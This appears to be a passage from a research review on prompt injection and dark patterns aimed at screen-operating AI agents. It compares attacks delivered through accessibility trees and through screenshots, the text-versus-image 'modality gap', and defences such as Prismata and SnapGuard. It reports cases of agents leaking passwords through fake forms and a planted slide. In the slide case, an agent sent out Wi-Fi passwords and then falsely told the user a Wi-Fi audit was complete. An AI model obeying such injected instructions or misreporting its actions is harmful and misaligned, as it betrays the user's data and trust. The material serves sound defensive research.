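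Removing the coordinates reversed the ranking. The screenshot agent then clicked on the pop-up in only 11.3% of steps, probably because GPT-4-Turbo couldn't click accurately. Without any pop-ups, it completed 18% of the tasks from screenshots and 52% with Set-of-Mark. The Set-of-Mark agent didn't have to aim because the software had put a number on the pop-up. Models now click much more accurately, so a current screenshot agent would probably not be protected in this way.

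Most of these comparisons change two of the agent's inputs at once, since a Set-of-Mark agent gets both the numbers and the tree. The empty description, by contrast, only removes the payload from the tree, and it cut the rate by 23.7 points on OSWorld and 19.2 on VisualWebArena. The text in the tree therefore added a good deal to the attack, although the image was enough in about two-thirds of the OSWorld steps.

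### The same payload in the tree, the screenshot or both

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of the payload's channel in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, and used the results to motivate an adversarial training method. Their agent ran on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, and always received both a screenshot and an accessibility tree. It performed small web tasks from the MiniWob++ collection, such as choosing a date, and its instructions contained invented private data, including passwords.

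A second copy of Gemma played the attacker. At each step, it received the clean page and the agent's task, but not the private data or the agent's instructions. It wrote a fragment of HTML, such as a fake error message with a form, which software inserted into the page. To attack through the tree alone, the researchers then gave the agent the altered tree with a screenshot of the clean page. To attack through the image alone, they did the reverse.

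The attacker followed the same procedure in every condition and didn't know which view the agent would receive. In each condition, the researchers ran 125 tasks eight times each, for a total of 1,000 episodes. Software searched the agent's commands for the private data and counted a match as a leak. The table gives percentages of episodes, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Where the payload was | Task completed without a leak | Private data leaked | Task failed without a leak |
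|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 36.9 | – | 63.1 |
| Tree only | 15.9 | 24.1 | 60.0 |
| Screenshot only | 15.6 | 34.4 | 50.0 |
| Both | 15.8 | 35.7 | 48.5 |

The attack through the image caused 10.3 more leaks per 100 episodes than the attack through the tree. This difference is about five times its standard error if the episodes are treated as independent. Each task appears eight times, so they aren't fully independent, but the difference is still hard to attribute to chance. Putting the payload in both the image and the tree raised the leak rate by only 1.3 points over the image alone, which could easily be chance.

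Each of the three attacks cut the agent's task completion rate from 36.9% to about 16%, whichever channel carried the payload, but the attacks through the image leaked private data far more often. A test that measured only task completion would not have shown this difference between the channels.

Several features of the experiment may have favoured the image. MiniWob++ pages are tiny, and the published example shows a fake error box 150 pixels wide on top of the task, so the payload can take up much of the screenshot. In the tree, the same box becomes a few lines among others and loses its position, size and colour. The attacker also wrote complete, styled page elements and never wrote text for an agent reading the tree.

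The 34.4% figure is a good estimate of how often Gemma tried to hand over the data in these conditions, but not necessarily of how often an attacker would have received it. When only the screenshot contained the fake form, the agent's tree had no entries for the form's fields, and a command containing the password would count as a leak even if it named the wrong field.

### Text and images on Windows and macOS

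*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite. DTap is a collection of more than 50 simulated services and computer systems for testing agent security. One comparison used 100 tasks on Windows 11 and an agent built with OpenAI's Agents SDK and running GPT-5.2. The agent could look at the screen, click, and type commands in PowerShell.

The user always asked for something harmless, such as renaming a picture. The attacker's text arrived in the responses to the agent's commands or in files planted on the computer, not through an accessibility tree. The attacker's images were fabricated screenshots, dialog boxes or pictures with words in them. An attack that involved stealing data counted as a success only if the data reached a server outside the computer, which is a stricter test than searching the agent's commands.

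The attacks succeeded in 28.0% of tasks with text alone, 1.0% with images alone and 35.0% with both. In a repeat on macOS with 50 tasks, the rates were 30.0%, 2.0% and 38.0%. With images alone, one attack succeeded in each experiment, and both were attempts to spy on the user.

Images appeared useful as support for text. With images added, the attacker succeeded on seven more tasks on Windows and four more on macOS. Gains of that size could be due to chance, but adding images didn't lower the success rate in any of the six risk categories on either system.

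An image alone can still cause serious harm. In another example, a user asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look at a slide saved on the desktop and deal with any action items. An attacker had added a line disguised as company policy at the bottom of the slide. The agent opened the image, treated the line as an action item, and sent the computer's saved Wi-Fi passwords to the attacker. It then told the user that a Wi-Fi audit was complete.

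That user had asked the agent to look at the picture. In many Windows tasks, the agent could do everything by typing commands and might never open an image, but it received the response to each command automatically. The comparison doesn't separate agents that never saw the malicious image from agents that saw it and ignored it, so the 1.0% may reflect how rarely agents saw the image as well as how rarely they acted on it.

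The payloads in the two channels also weren't equivalent. Chen and colleagues used an automated attacker that could combine several methods, then removed the image or the text to see how much each contributed. An image designed to support a false policy in a file may have little effect without the file. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by taking both views from the same altered page.

The Windows figures also contain an unexplained discrepancy. Chen and colleagues describe the 35.0% rate for combined text and images as matching their main result for GPT-5.2 on Windows, but that result is 13.0%. This makes the absolute rates doubtful. The gap between text and images is more credible because it is very large and also appears on macOS.

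### Adding a screenshot to the tree

The calendar experiment in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* varies the agent's inputs while keeping the attack the same. The attacker put persuasive text and a button or link in an event's location field, and the attack succeeded if Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked through to the attacker's site.

The rise from 8.7% to 10.5% when the agent also received screenshots isn't statistically significant (p > 0.5). With about 105 runs in each condition, the 95% confidence interval ranges from a 6-point decrease to a 10-point increase, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. An effect as large as the one Liu and colleagues measured between text and images would be at the edge of that range.

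The attacks in this test were also weak. Gemini clicked in 30% of runs across the benchmark's six websites, but only about 9% on this one. Low rates can hide a difference between inputs, as the very high rates did in the pop-up study.

On the same benchmark, results can vary widely within a single channel. In a separate test on a copy of Gmail, three models received only the tree and faced 35 attacks that used buttons and 35 matching attacks that used links. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% of the buttons and 9% of the links. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and gpt-oss-120b each clicked 46% of the buttons and 6% of the links.

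Tailoring the text to the user's task also had a large effect. For one calendar task, the researchers rewrote up to a fifth of the attack's wording, for example to mention "meeting details" instead of "content". The average success rate across six models rose from 3.3% to 18.6%. Researchers who compare channels but let the wording or the type of control vary could therefore mistake one of these effects for an effect of the channel.

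### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users towards a choice against their interests without giving an explicit command. On the kettle page, it might be a pre-ticked box that adds a warranty, or a countdown timer for a sale that never ends. The attacker is usually the website's owner, and the target is usually a person. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review by consumer-protection agencies that found possible dark patterns on nearly 76% of the websites and apps examined.

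The screenshot and the tree can present the same dark pattern differently. A refusal button in pale grey may look disabled in a screenshot, while the tree lists it as an ordinary button. A warranty box that is easy to miss on the page may have its own line in the tree, marked "checked". The tree might therefore protect an agent from tricks that depend on appearance, but it would still include false claims about how many other shoppers are looking at a product.

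In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built 600 tasks on generated websites and collected another 100 from real ones. They counted a dark pattern as effective if the agent ended up with the unwanted outcome, even if it also did what the user asked. On the generated sites, dark patterns worked on six agents 60% to 79% of the time, and on people 31% of the time. Without the dark patterns, the agents completed nearly every task and never produced the unwanted outcome.

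Dark patterns that put obstacles in the agent's way worked best, followed by claims about what other customers were doing. More reasoning could make an agent more susceptible. Dark patterns worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash about 38% of the time with a small reasoning budget and 71% with a large one. In one example, under both budgets, the model closed a pop-up promoting a particular air fryer. With the larger budget, it later treated the promotion as a possible sign of quality and bought that air fryer.

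Cuvin and colleagues tested the effect of the input by giving the open model GLM-4.5V three versions of the generated pages. The table gives percentages of tasks, and its first two columns overlap because an agent can buy both the right kettle and the unwanted warranty.

| Input | Task completed | Dark pattern worked | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 41.7 | 45.0 | 26.7 |
| Screenshot with Set-of-Mark | 46.7 | 65.0 | 11.7 |
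| Coordinates of clickable elements only | 0.0 | 6.7 | 93.3 |

The agent with coordinates alone had by far the lowest dark-pattern rate, but only because it could hardly do anything. Failures also affect the comparison between the tree and the screenshot, though less. If "failed" means that the agent neither completed the task nor produced the unwanted outcome, which fits the figures, the failures can be excluded. Dark patterns then worked in 61% of the remaining tasks with the tree and 74% with the screenshot and marks, which narrows the gap from 20 points to 12.

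The test may also have used only 60 tasks, since all nine percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 60. If so, the original 20-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 37 points, and chance could explain the 12-point gap that remains after excluding failures. The test also replaced the tree with a marked screenshot instead of adding a screenshot to it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the image.

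Ersoy and colleagues provide evidence that capability doesn't fully explain the effect. They built a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on or off. In their main tests, they ran six web agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a site contained one dark pattern, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average.

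The researchers also tested agents with vision turned on and off. With vision on, most agents fell for more dark patterns and completed fewer tasks. GLM-4.5V may have met more dark patterns with screenshots because it got further through its tasks, but that explanation fits poorly for agents that completed fewer tasks. The two studies used different agents and websites, and both found that visual input tended to make dark patterns more effective.

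### Where the results conflict

The table gives the main comparisons, listing results in the same order as the conditions. The newest model in it is GPT-5.2.

| Study | Model | Agent's inputs | Attack | Unit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Screenshot; Set-of-Mark with tree | Pop-up | Step | 93.3%; 91.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Set-of-Mark with tree | Pop-up with a description in the tree; without one | Step | 91.8%; 68.1% |
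| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | Screenshot and tree | Fake page elements in the tree; screenshot; both | Episode | 24.1%; 34.4%; 35.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Command responses, files and images on Windows | Malicious text; images; both | Task | 28.0%; 1.0%; 35.0% |
| *It's a TRAP!* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tree; tree and screenshot | Persuasive text with a button or link | Episode | 8.7%; 10.5% |
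| Cuvin and colleagues | GLM-4.5V | Tree; screenshot with Set-of-Mark | Dark patterns | Task | 45.0%; 65.0% |
| Ersoy and colleagues | Several agents | Vision off; vision on | Dark patterns | Episode | Higher for most agents with vision on |

The results of Liu and colleagues conflict most sharply with those of Chen and colleagues. Attacks on Gemma succeeded more often when the payload was in the image, while image attacks on GPT-5.2 almost never succeeded unless there was also malicious text. The difference in units can't explain this reversal, because each comparison uses a single unit.

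The two studies also found different effects when an attacker used both channels. If text and images had worked independently on Gemma, the combined attack would have succeeded about 50% of the time, but it succeeded 35.7% of the time. The text seems to have added almost nothing to the image. On GPT-5.2, the combined attack would have succeeded about 29% of the time if the effects were independent, but it succeeded 35.0% of the time, so the images may have made the text more convincing.

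In the pop-up study, removing the payload from the tree but leaving it in the image lowered GPT-4-Turbo's rate by 23.7 points. The same removal changed Gemma's rate by 1.3 points. The sizes aren't directly comparable because one rate counts steps and the other counts episodes, but the text clearly mattered in the first experiment and had no detectable effect in the second.

The evidence is also mixed on whether giving an agent a screenshot makes it easier to attack. Visual input generally made agents more susceptible to dark patterns, but it made no detectable difference to the calendar attacks on Gemini. In Deivasigamani and colleagues' Android tests, which used written instructions as attacks, adding screenshots to the tree lowered the average attack success rate in three of four comparisons.

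## Why models obey written text more readily than images

An instruction in a customer's review can reach the model as characters or as part of a picture. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, found that models follow the same instruction much more often when it arrives as characters. They call this difference the modality gap, where a modality is a form of input such as text, images or sound. The gap explains some, but not all, of the conflicting results on input channels.

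### Two instructions at once

The researchers wrote 21 pairs of harmless instructions that a model can't follow together, such as replying "HELLO" and replying "GOODBYE", or writing in French and writing in German. They gave six models one instruction as text and the other as words in an image. They also swapped the instructions between the two channels and varied which came first, for 420 trials per model.

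All six models nearly always followed an instruction that arrived alone, whether it came as text or as an image, so they could read the images and act on them. When text and image instructions arrived together, every model favoured the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the text about twice as often as the image, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. With 420 trials, that ratio means Kimi followed the image about once, so the exact multiple matters less than the preference for text.

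Zhang and colleagues trace the gap to instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on mostly text examples to carry out requests. Images usually appear in training as something to describe or answer questions about. A model may therefore learn to carry out commands given as text but only to report the words in an image.

### Drawing untrusted text as a picture

The researchers used this gap to build a defence called Pictionary. Software converts text from untrusted sources into images of black letters on a white background before the model receives it. The user's request and the developer's instructions stay as text. The software usually can't identify which emails or web pages an attacker has written, so it converts everything the agent's tools return.

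Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on two benchmarks. In DirectInject, the user provides a document that contains a hidden instruction to use an unrelated tool. In AgentDojo, the agent does banking, travel and office tasks, and its tools return results that contain hidden instructions. With seven fixed attack wordings, presenting the text as an image never raised the attack success rate. On DirectInject, the rate fell from 75.0% to zero for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 64.3% for Grok 4.3.

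Adaptive attackers are a harder test. One automated attacker learned short phrases to add to an attack, another wrote and revised whole attacks, and seven experts spent 144 hours writing their own. The researchers pooled these attacks and tried each one on six models in both forms. The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo cases in which at least one attack worked.

| Model | Fixed attacks, text | Fixed attacks, image | Adaptive attacks, text | Adaptive attacks, image |
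|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 97.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2 | 7.7 | 83.3 | 31.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8 | 12.3 | 77.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0 | 49.2 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 11.9 |

The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable, because the fixed attacks covered 130 cases in four settings and the adaptive attacks covered only banking. Against adaptive attacks, the defence helped three models substantially but hardly helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the improvement appears to be a single case each. The strongest models resisted most attacks, whether shown as text or images, and most of the few attacks that succeeded as text also succeeded as images.

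Claude Haiku 4.5's large drop also comes from an unusual set-up. The researchers told the model to act without asking for clarification because no attack in their trials succeeded under the default instructions.

Attacks written for text often fail when shown as images, which can make converting text to images look like a stronger defence than it is. On DirectInject, phrases optimised as text worked on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 92.9% of the time as text and 14.3% as images. When the attacker optimised against images instead, the success rate for images rose to 56.1%.

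### What the defence costs

Models usually still understood the drawn text. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, three models lost between 0.9 and 2.1 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, which has agents repair real software, Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%.

Each of those scores comes from 100 tasks, so chance could explain either drop on its own. But the agents' edit records point to a real cause. To change a line of code, the agent had to quote the existing line exactly, and one misread character made the edit fail. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of edits that failed because the quoted text didn't match rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. For Kimi-K2.6, it rose from 3.8% to 14.5%, but an agent can retry a failed edit, which may be why Kimi-K2.6's score didn't fall.

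Long account numbers caused similar errors, especially those with runs of repeated digits. The defence also raised the cost of a task by 26% to 55%, because an image of a short tool result uses more tokens than the same result as text.

Models can also do worse at combining facts when they read text as images. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, gave six models documents as text or as page images. On questions that needed two pieces of evidence, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.2 with text and 36.7 with images, but three of the other models scored no lower with images.

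### Reading a command without following it

A simpler explanation for the gap than training would be that the models read text in images poorly. To test this, Liu and colleagues hid commands in the documents, each telling the model to add a marker to its answer, put the answer in a different format or replace it with a fixed phrase. They then asked the models either to answer a question about the document or to copy out the hidden command.

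Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly copied 98% of the formatting commands in page images but obeyed only 58% of them. GPT-5-nano copied 54% and obeyed none. When the user gave permission to carry out commands in the document, Gemini obeyed them every time, although the page hadn't changed.

In another test, the researchers ran the page images through OCR and gave Qwen3-VL-8B the resulting text. Qwen obeyed 71% of the commands in the original text, 1% in the images and 42% in the OCR text. Converting the images back to text restored much of the commands' effect, even though the OCR text contained recognition errors.

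Zhang and colleagues found something similar. An attack can fail because the model misreads an account number while trying to obey, so they also counted attempts with incorrect details as successes. This raised the success rate for images by at most 6.2 points, much less than most of the gaps they measured. Reading errors therefore explain some failed attacks, but not the whole gap.

The gap between text and images can also shrink or disappear when the command or its presentation changes. In Liu and colleagues' main test, Qwen obeyed 5% of image commands to add a marker, but 78% of those to replace the whole answer. Enlarging the letters and widening the page image each raised obedience to replacement commands by more than 25 percentage points. When the attacker could try eight wordings, the gap for commands to add a marker or change the format almost closed for Qwen and Gemini, but stayed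 open for GPT-5-nano.

Liu and colleagues also examined where Qwen holds each kind of command by blocking the rest of the input from drawing on the command's positions. For commands to add a marker, this cut the success rate from 91% to zero with text, but only from 53% to 47% with images. Qwen's vision encoder compares all parts of a page before the language model receives them, and it had spread the command to patches elsewhere on the page. When the researchers replaced those other patches with ones from a clean page, the attack stopped working. An image command can therefore survive a filter that removes only the patches it covers, but this finding doesn't explain why models give image commands less weight.

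### Evidence on training

If instruction tuning creates the gap, the gap should be small before tuning. Zhang and colleagues compared four open models before and after tuning. The table gives the attack success rates on DirectInject, in percent.

| Model | Text, before | Text, after | Image, before | Image, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4 | 69.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
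| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0 | 57.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Tuning raised obedience to text more than obedience to images in all four models. But the largest model already had a gap of almost 48 points between the two before tuning, which widened it by only about 5. The comparison is also correlational, because developers change many things between a base model and its tuned release. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning amplifies the gap, but they don't claim that tuning is necessary for it.

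Three open models were then trained to answer 12,379 harmless written requests drawn as images, with no attacks in the training data. The success rate of image attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. The training left the vision encoders unchanged, so better vision is an unlikely explanation.

This is good evidence that training can change how readily a model obeys an image, but weaker evidence about where the original gap came from. Zhang and colleagues did not train a comparison group on the same requests as text or measure text attacks afterwards, so extra practice at following instructions might have made the models more obedient to both text and images.

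A separate test with sound fits the training explanation. When software read the untrusted text aloud to two models that accept audio, the attack success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.3% on one and from 50.5% to 15.8% on the other. The effect therefore doesn't seem specific to vision, and recordings, like images, usually appear in training as material to interpret.

Defensive training can carry over from text to images. *SecPO* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained only on text to resist malicious instructions. Attacks written on images, which the attacker could refine repeatedly, failed against this version on all three of the attacker's goals. They succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against the original model and one with an earlier defence.

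*Seeing Through Conflicts* (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, 2026) found that training a model on text to put the developer's instructions above the user's carries over only partly to requests that include images. When tested on harmful requests split between an image and text, Qwen3-VL-4B fully complied with 27.0% before the training, 11.2% after training on text alone, and 5.4% after training on text and images together.

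### What this means for agents that operate screens

Drawing text as an image can't help a screenshot agent, because its input is already an image. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case from their defence. A screenshot agent may already benefit from the modality gap, but Cao and colleagues still hijacked such agents in tests with visible instructions.

A builder could instead render a text-only agent's accessibility tree as an image. The agent would then have to copy element numbers from the image, and models sometimes misread exact strings like these. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

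*MobileInject* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of the gap in a GUI agent. Its Android agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and received both a screenshot and the interface as text. The researchers put the same malicious instruction in the screenshot, the text, or both, and checked the phone's final state to see whether the agent had carried it out.

| Where the instruction appeared | Attack success (%) |
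|---|---|
| Interface text, once | 68.8 |
| Interface text, twice | 72.9 |
| Screenshot, twice | 27.8 |
| Interface text and screenshot, once each | 85.4 |

Repeating the instruction in the screenshot did not raise the rate for that channel. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the 27.8% figure may come from a different set of runs. Unlike the other three percentages, it does not correspond to a whole number out of 48 runs. Even so, text was clearly the stronger single channel in this experiment.

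Zhang and colleagues expect the gap to be much smaller in models trained to operate interfaces, but they did not measure it. Such models learn to act on what they see, including the words on buttons and in dialogs, which might teach them to follow instructions that appear on the screen. But the training could also reinforce the tendency to follow instructions only from text input, because in recordings like those used to train MolmoWeb, the task is given as text and the screenshot shows where to click.

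Both possibilities are conjecture. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash can't settle the question, because that model predates Google's built-in computer use. A proper test would compare how one model responds to the same command in the tree and in the screenshot, before and after interface training.

### Why the channel experiments disagree

The modality gap fits the Windows tests on GPT-5.2, where text attacks worked far better than image attacks. But Gemma-3-27B leaked more data when the attack was in the screenshot, and the dark-pattern studies also seem to conflict with the gap.

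Part of the confusion comes from not distinguishing screenshots that replace text from screenshots added to it. If models obey images less readily than text, moving an instruction from the text to an image should make them less likely to follow it. Adding a screenshot leaves the instruction in the text and shows it to the agent a second time. In a direct test by Wang and colleagues, the instruction worked most often when it appeared in both inputs, and in 30 of 108 cases it worked only when it appeared in both. *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025), an earlier study of phone agents, had a similar result with misleading content. Under attack, GPT-4o's accuracy was 40.4% with text alone and 32.6% with text and screenshots. This does not explain the result for Gemma, on which the combined attack worked hardly better than the image alone.

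Another likely reason is that the experiments measure different behaviours. The conflict test measured which command a model obeys. An agent that mistakes a fake login form for a real one types the password as part of its task, so the attack doesn't need a command. Many dark patterns work the same way.

Models don't favour text so consistently when the text and image make conflicting claims. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, found that some models tend to report what is in the image and others what is in the caption. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) offers a reason. In its experiments, adding errors to the text or blurring the image shifted models smoothly towards the more reliable source. A preference for text may therefore often mean that the text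 was the clearer evidence.

A fake form might be more convincing in a screenshot than in a tree, because the screenshot preserves the form's appearance. That could explain the Gemma result, but this is conjecture because none of these experiments sent both a plain command and a fake form through each channel of the same agent.

Refusing harmful requests is a separate behaviour. Earlier research found that models sometimes refuse a harmful request as text but comply when it appears in an image, which seems to give images more authority than text. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is compatible with models obeying text more readily, because models may be worse at both refusing harmful requests and following commands when the words are in an image. Another part of the explanation is that in some of these attacks the user's text also tells the model to follow the image. Liu and colleagues'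 permission test supports this, since the same image command became much more effective once the user allowed it. The theft of Wi-Fi passwords through a slide is also consistent with this explanation, since the user had asked the agent to deal with the slide's action items.

Models sometimes follow instructions in an image without being given permission, though. When Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *MM-IFEval-Pro*, asked models only to transcribe images that contained a printed task, some did the task instead.

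Differences between models could also be enough to reverse a result. In Liu and colleagues' main test, which used the same documents and commands for every model, GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 5.5 never obeyed formatting commands in images, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite obeyed them 60% of the time. Defensive training may contribute to such differences. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes OpenAI's automated system for attacking its own models, whose attacks include malicious instructions in computer-use screenshots. It is not known whether training against such attacks affected GPT-5.2's results on Windows.

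Layout may also matter. Qwen added the attacker's marker in about 5% of cases when the command was inside a page image, but in more than half when the command appeared alone on a page and referred to the user's question. Prominence may have made the fake error boxes shown to Gemma more effective. But Liu and colleagues changed both the wording and the position of the command, and they tested documents instead of web pages, so applying their result to Gemma is also conjecture.

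## Defences suited to each input channel

Rendering untrusted text as an image makes the agent less likely to adopt the instructions in it. Other defences reduce reach, by keeping the payload out of the agent's input, or execution, by stopping the harmful action before the agent completes it. Defences that reduce reach depend heavily on the input type, because software can't filter an image the way it filters a page tree. Those that reduce execution mostly work the same way for every input type, because clicking "Place order" has the same effect whichever input the agent used.

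### Filtering page text by its author

Most rules for shortening a page ignore who wrote the text. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence developed at UC Berkeley that tries to separate a website's own content from everyone else's. But software has to read a page to decide which parts to trust, and the attacker's text could fool that software too.

Prismata judges each element only by its path in the DOM, which is the chain of nested elements leading from the top of the page down to it. The path to the kettle page's "Add to basket" button might consist of the page body, the product panel and the button itself. A customer's review is on a different branch of the DOM, so nothing in it can influence the decision about the button.

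Suppose the user asks for a well-reviewed kettle. Prismata combines four steps:

1. A language model reads only the user's request and decides which kinds of content the task needs. Here it would keep customer reviews and drop advertisements.
2. For each button, link and form field, a model reads the path and the request, and decides whether the task needs that control.
3. A model labels elements by author, working down from the top of the page and labelling each one before it sees what is inside. When it reaches a sign of user-written content, such as the heading "Customer reviews" or a container the developer named "review-card", everything inside gets the same label. Nothing can have more trust than its container.
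4. Ordinary software enforces the decisions. It removes content the task doesn't need, strips the identifiers from elements the agent may only read, and rejects any action the agent has no permission to take.

The third step adapts a 1977 model of data integrity by K. J. Biba. Steps 2 and 3 each assign a permission to an element e, and the software applies the stricter one:

permission(e) = min(permission from the task check, permission from the author label)

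| Item on the kettle page | Author | Needed for the task? | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add to basket" button | Shop | Yes | Text it can read and a button it can press |
| "Change password" button | Shop | No | No working button |
| Customer review | Customer | Yes | Text it can read, with nothing to press |
| Advertisement | Outside company | No | Nothing |

Villa and colleagues tested Prismata on WebArena with a text-only agent running GPT-5.4 mini. They added malicious pop-ups that offered a shortcut, claimed the task was already complete, or told the agent to ignore its instructions. They counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the pop-up. The percentages in the table are averages over three runs.

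| Pop-up | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Prismata | Task success, no defence | Task success, Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29.9 | 26.6 |
| Shortcut | 63.9 | 2.1 | 11.2 | 24.4 |
| Task complete | 92.5 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 24.8 |
| Ignore instructions | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.9 |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 23.0 |

On safe pages, the agent completed about one-ninth fewer tasks with the defence than without it. When attackers revised their pop-ups to get around the defence, none of the three kinds of pop-up succeeded on a set of 20 tasks. Zero successes in 20 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to 17%.

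This defence works well against pop-ups, because a shopping task rarely needs an advertisement. Attacks in content the task needs are harder to stop. If the user asks for a well-reviewed kettle, a malicious review stays in the agent's input. The review can't make the agent change the password, because that button no longer works, but it can still lead the agent to buy the wrong kettle. Villa and colleagues leave the problem of fake reviews to the websites that publish them.

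Prismata also relies on websites marking user-written content clearly. In a sample of 5,664 pages, language models identified 90,408 pieces of content by users or outside companies. Of these, 1,086 contained a control that an agent could operate, and 94 of those had no earlier sign of who wrote them. Villa and colleagues report the 94 as 0.1% of all the pieces, but they are 8.7% of the pieces with a control. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, and following a link shouldn't change anything on a well-built site.

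On 20 tasks, the extra checks raised the cost of model requests from $1.11 to $1.62 and their combined duration from about 1,650 seconds to 4,130, although many of the requests ran in parallel. Prismata filters only text, so if the agent also received a screenshot, the pop-up would still appear in it unless the software covered it up.

### Detecting attacks in screenshots

Because a screenshot has no DOM paths to follow, most defences for screenshot agents classify the whole image as safe or malicious, and stop the agent if they find an attack. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this with two tests that need little compute.

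One test measures how much the level of detail varies across the image. At each pixel, the software calculates the gradient ∇x, which is large where the brightness changes sharply. It then takes the variance of the gradients' sizes:

φ(x) = mean(‖∇x‖²) − (mean‖∇x‖)²

A normal page mixes text, photographs and blank areas, so its score is high. Du and colleagues found that malicious images often look smoother and score lower. They treat a score below 4,450 as suspicious, a threshold they chose so that at most 5% of safe images would fall below it.

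The other test checks for suspicious words. The software inverts the near-white areas of the image to bring out faint text, then runs OCR on both the original and the altered image. It searches the extracted text for requests to click something, enter a password, follow a link or disregard the task.

On average, SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks and raised false alarms on 9% of safe images, taking 1.81 seconds per image. GPT-4o, when asked directly whether an image was malicious, caught 55% with no false alarms but took 14.5 seconds. The 9% average understates the false-alarm rate for screenshot agents because it combines a 4% rate on individual pictures with a 14% rate on screenshots. If each screenshot in a ten-step task had an independent 14% chance of a false alarm, 78% of safe tasks would trigger at least one. Successive screenshots usually look alike, so the real figure would probably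 be lower, but still high enough to interrupt many safe tasks.

The test images came from *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 12 detectors on text and images from published attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught by PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4o to judge text, and by two image detectors. SnapGuard's figures come from Du and colleagues' tests on a slightly different version of the collection.

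| Attack | PromptArmor, text | GPT-4o, image | SnapGuard, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly invisible form fields with explicit instructions | 92 | 78 | 80 |
| Instructions in forum posts and issue reports | 61 | 93 | 71 |
| Pop-ups | 1 | 75 | 70 |
| Altered pixels across the page | – | 0 | 53 |
| Altered product photograph within a screenshot | – | 0 | 13 |

The pop-ups were easy to detect in screenshots but almost impossible to detect as text, because other wording obscured their instructions. The form fields were easier to detect as text. A combined-input agent could therefore benefit from both kinds of detector. But some attacks defeated both. When a form field's text described it as the right place for the user's details but gave no instruction, every text detector missed it, and the screenshot didn't change.

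False alarms also accumulate when a page contains many pieces of text. Combined, the text detectors wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports. Pages contain 6.7 of these on average, so Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 15% of harmless pages would trigger an alarm. Attackers can also adapt their wording. PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36% when the researchers rewrote malicious posts to remove the explicit instructions but keep the intent.

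### Why high detection scores may not carry over

A detector can score well in a test by responding to something that happens to accompany the attacks. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) demonstrates this with a hidden-state probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations before the model chooses an action.

They used recordings of web tasks and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They added a banner with a malicious instruction to one screenshot in each recording, then trained the probe to separate altered screenshots from clean ones. The probe's AUC, the chance that it gives a random altered screenshot a higher score than a random clean one, was 0.998. Guessing would give 0.5.

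They then changed what the banner said while keeping its position and style.

| Banner | AUC against clean screenshots | AUC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless command | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Blank rectangle | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe detected gibberish as reliably as it detected the attack, and couldn't distinguish between them. It had mostly learned to recognise banners containing text, so in a real browser it might flag every cookie notice. The score of 0.718 for harmless commands could reflect some sensitivity to meaning, but the test included only 20 recordings and five harmless commands.

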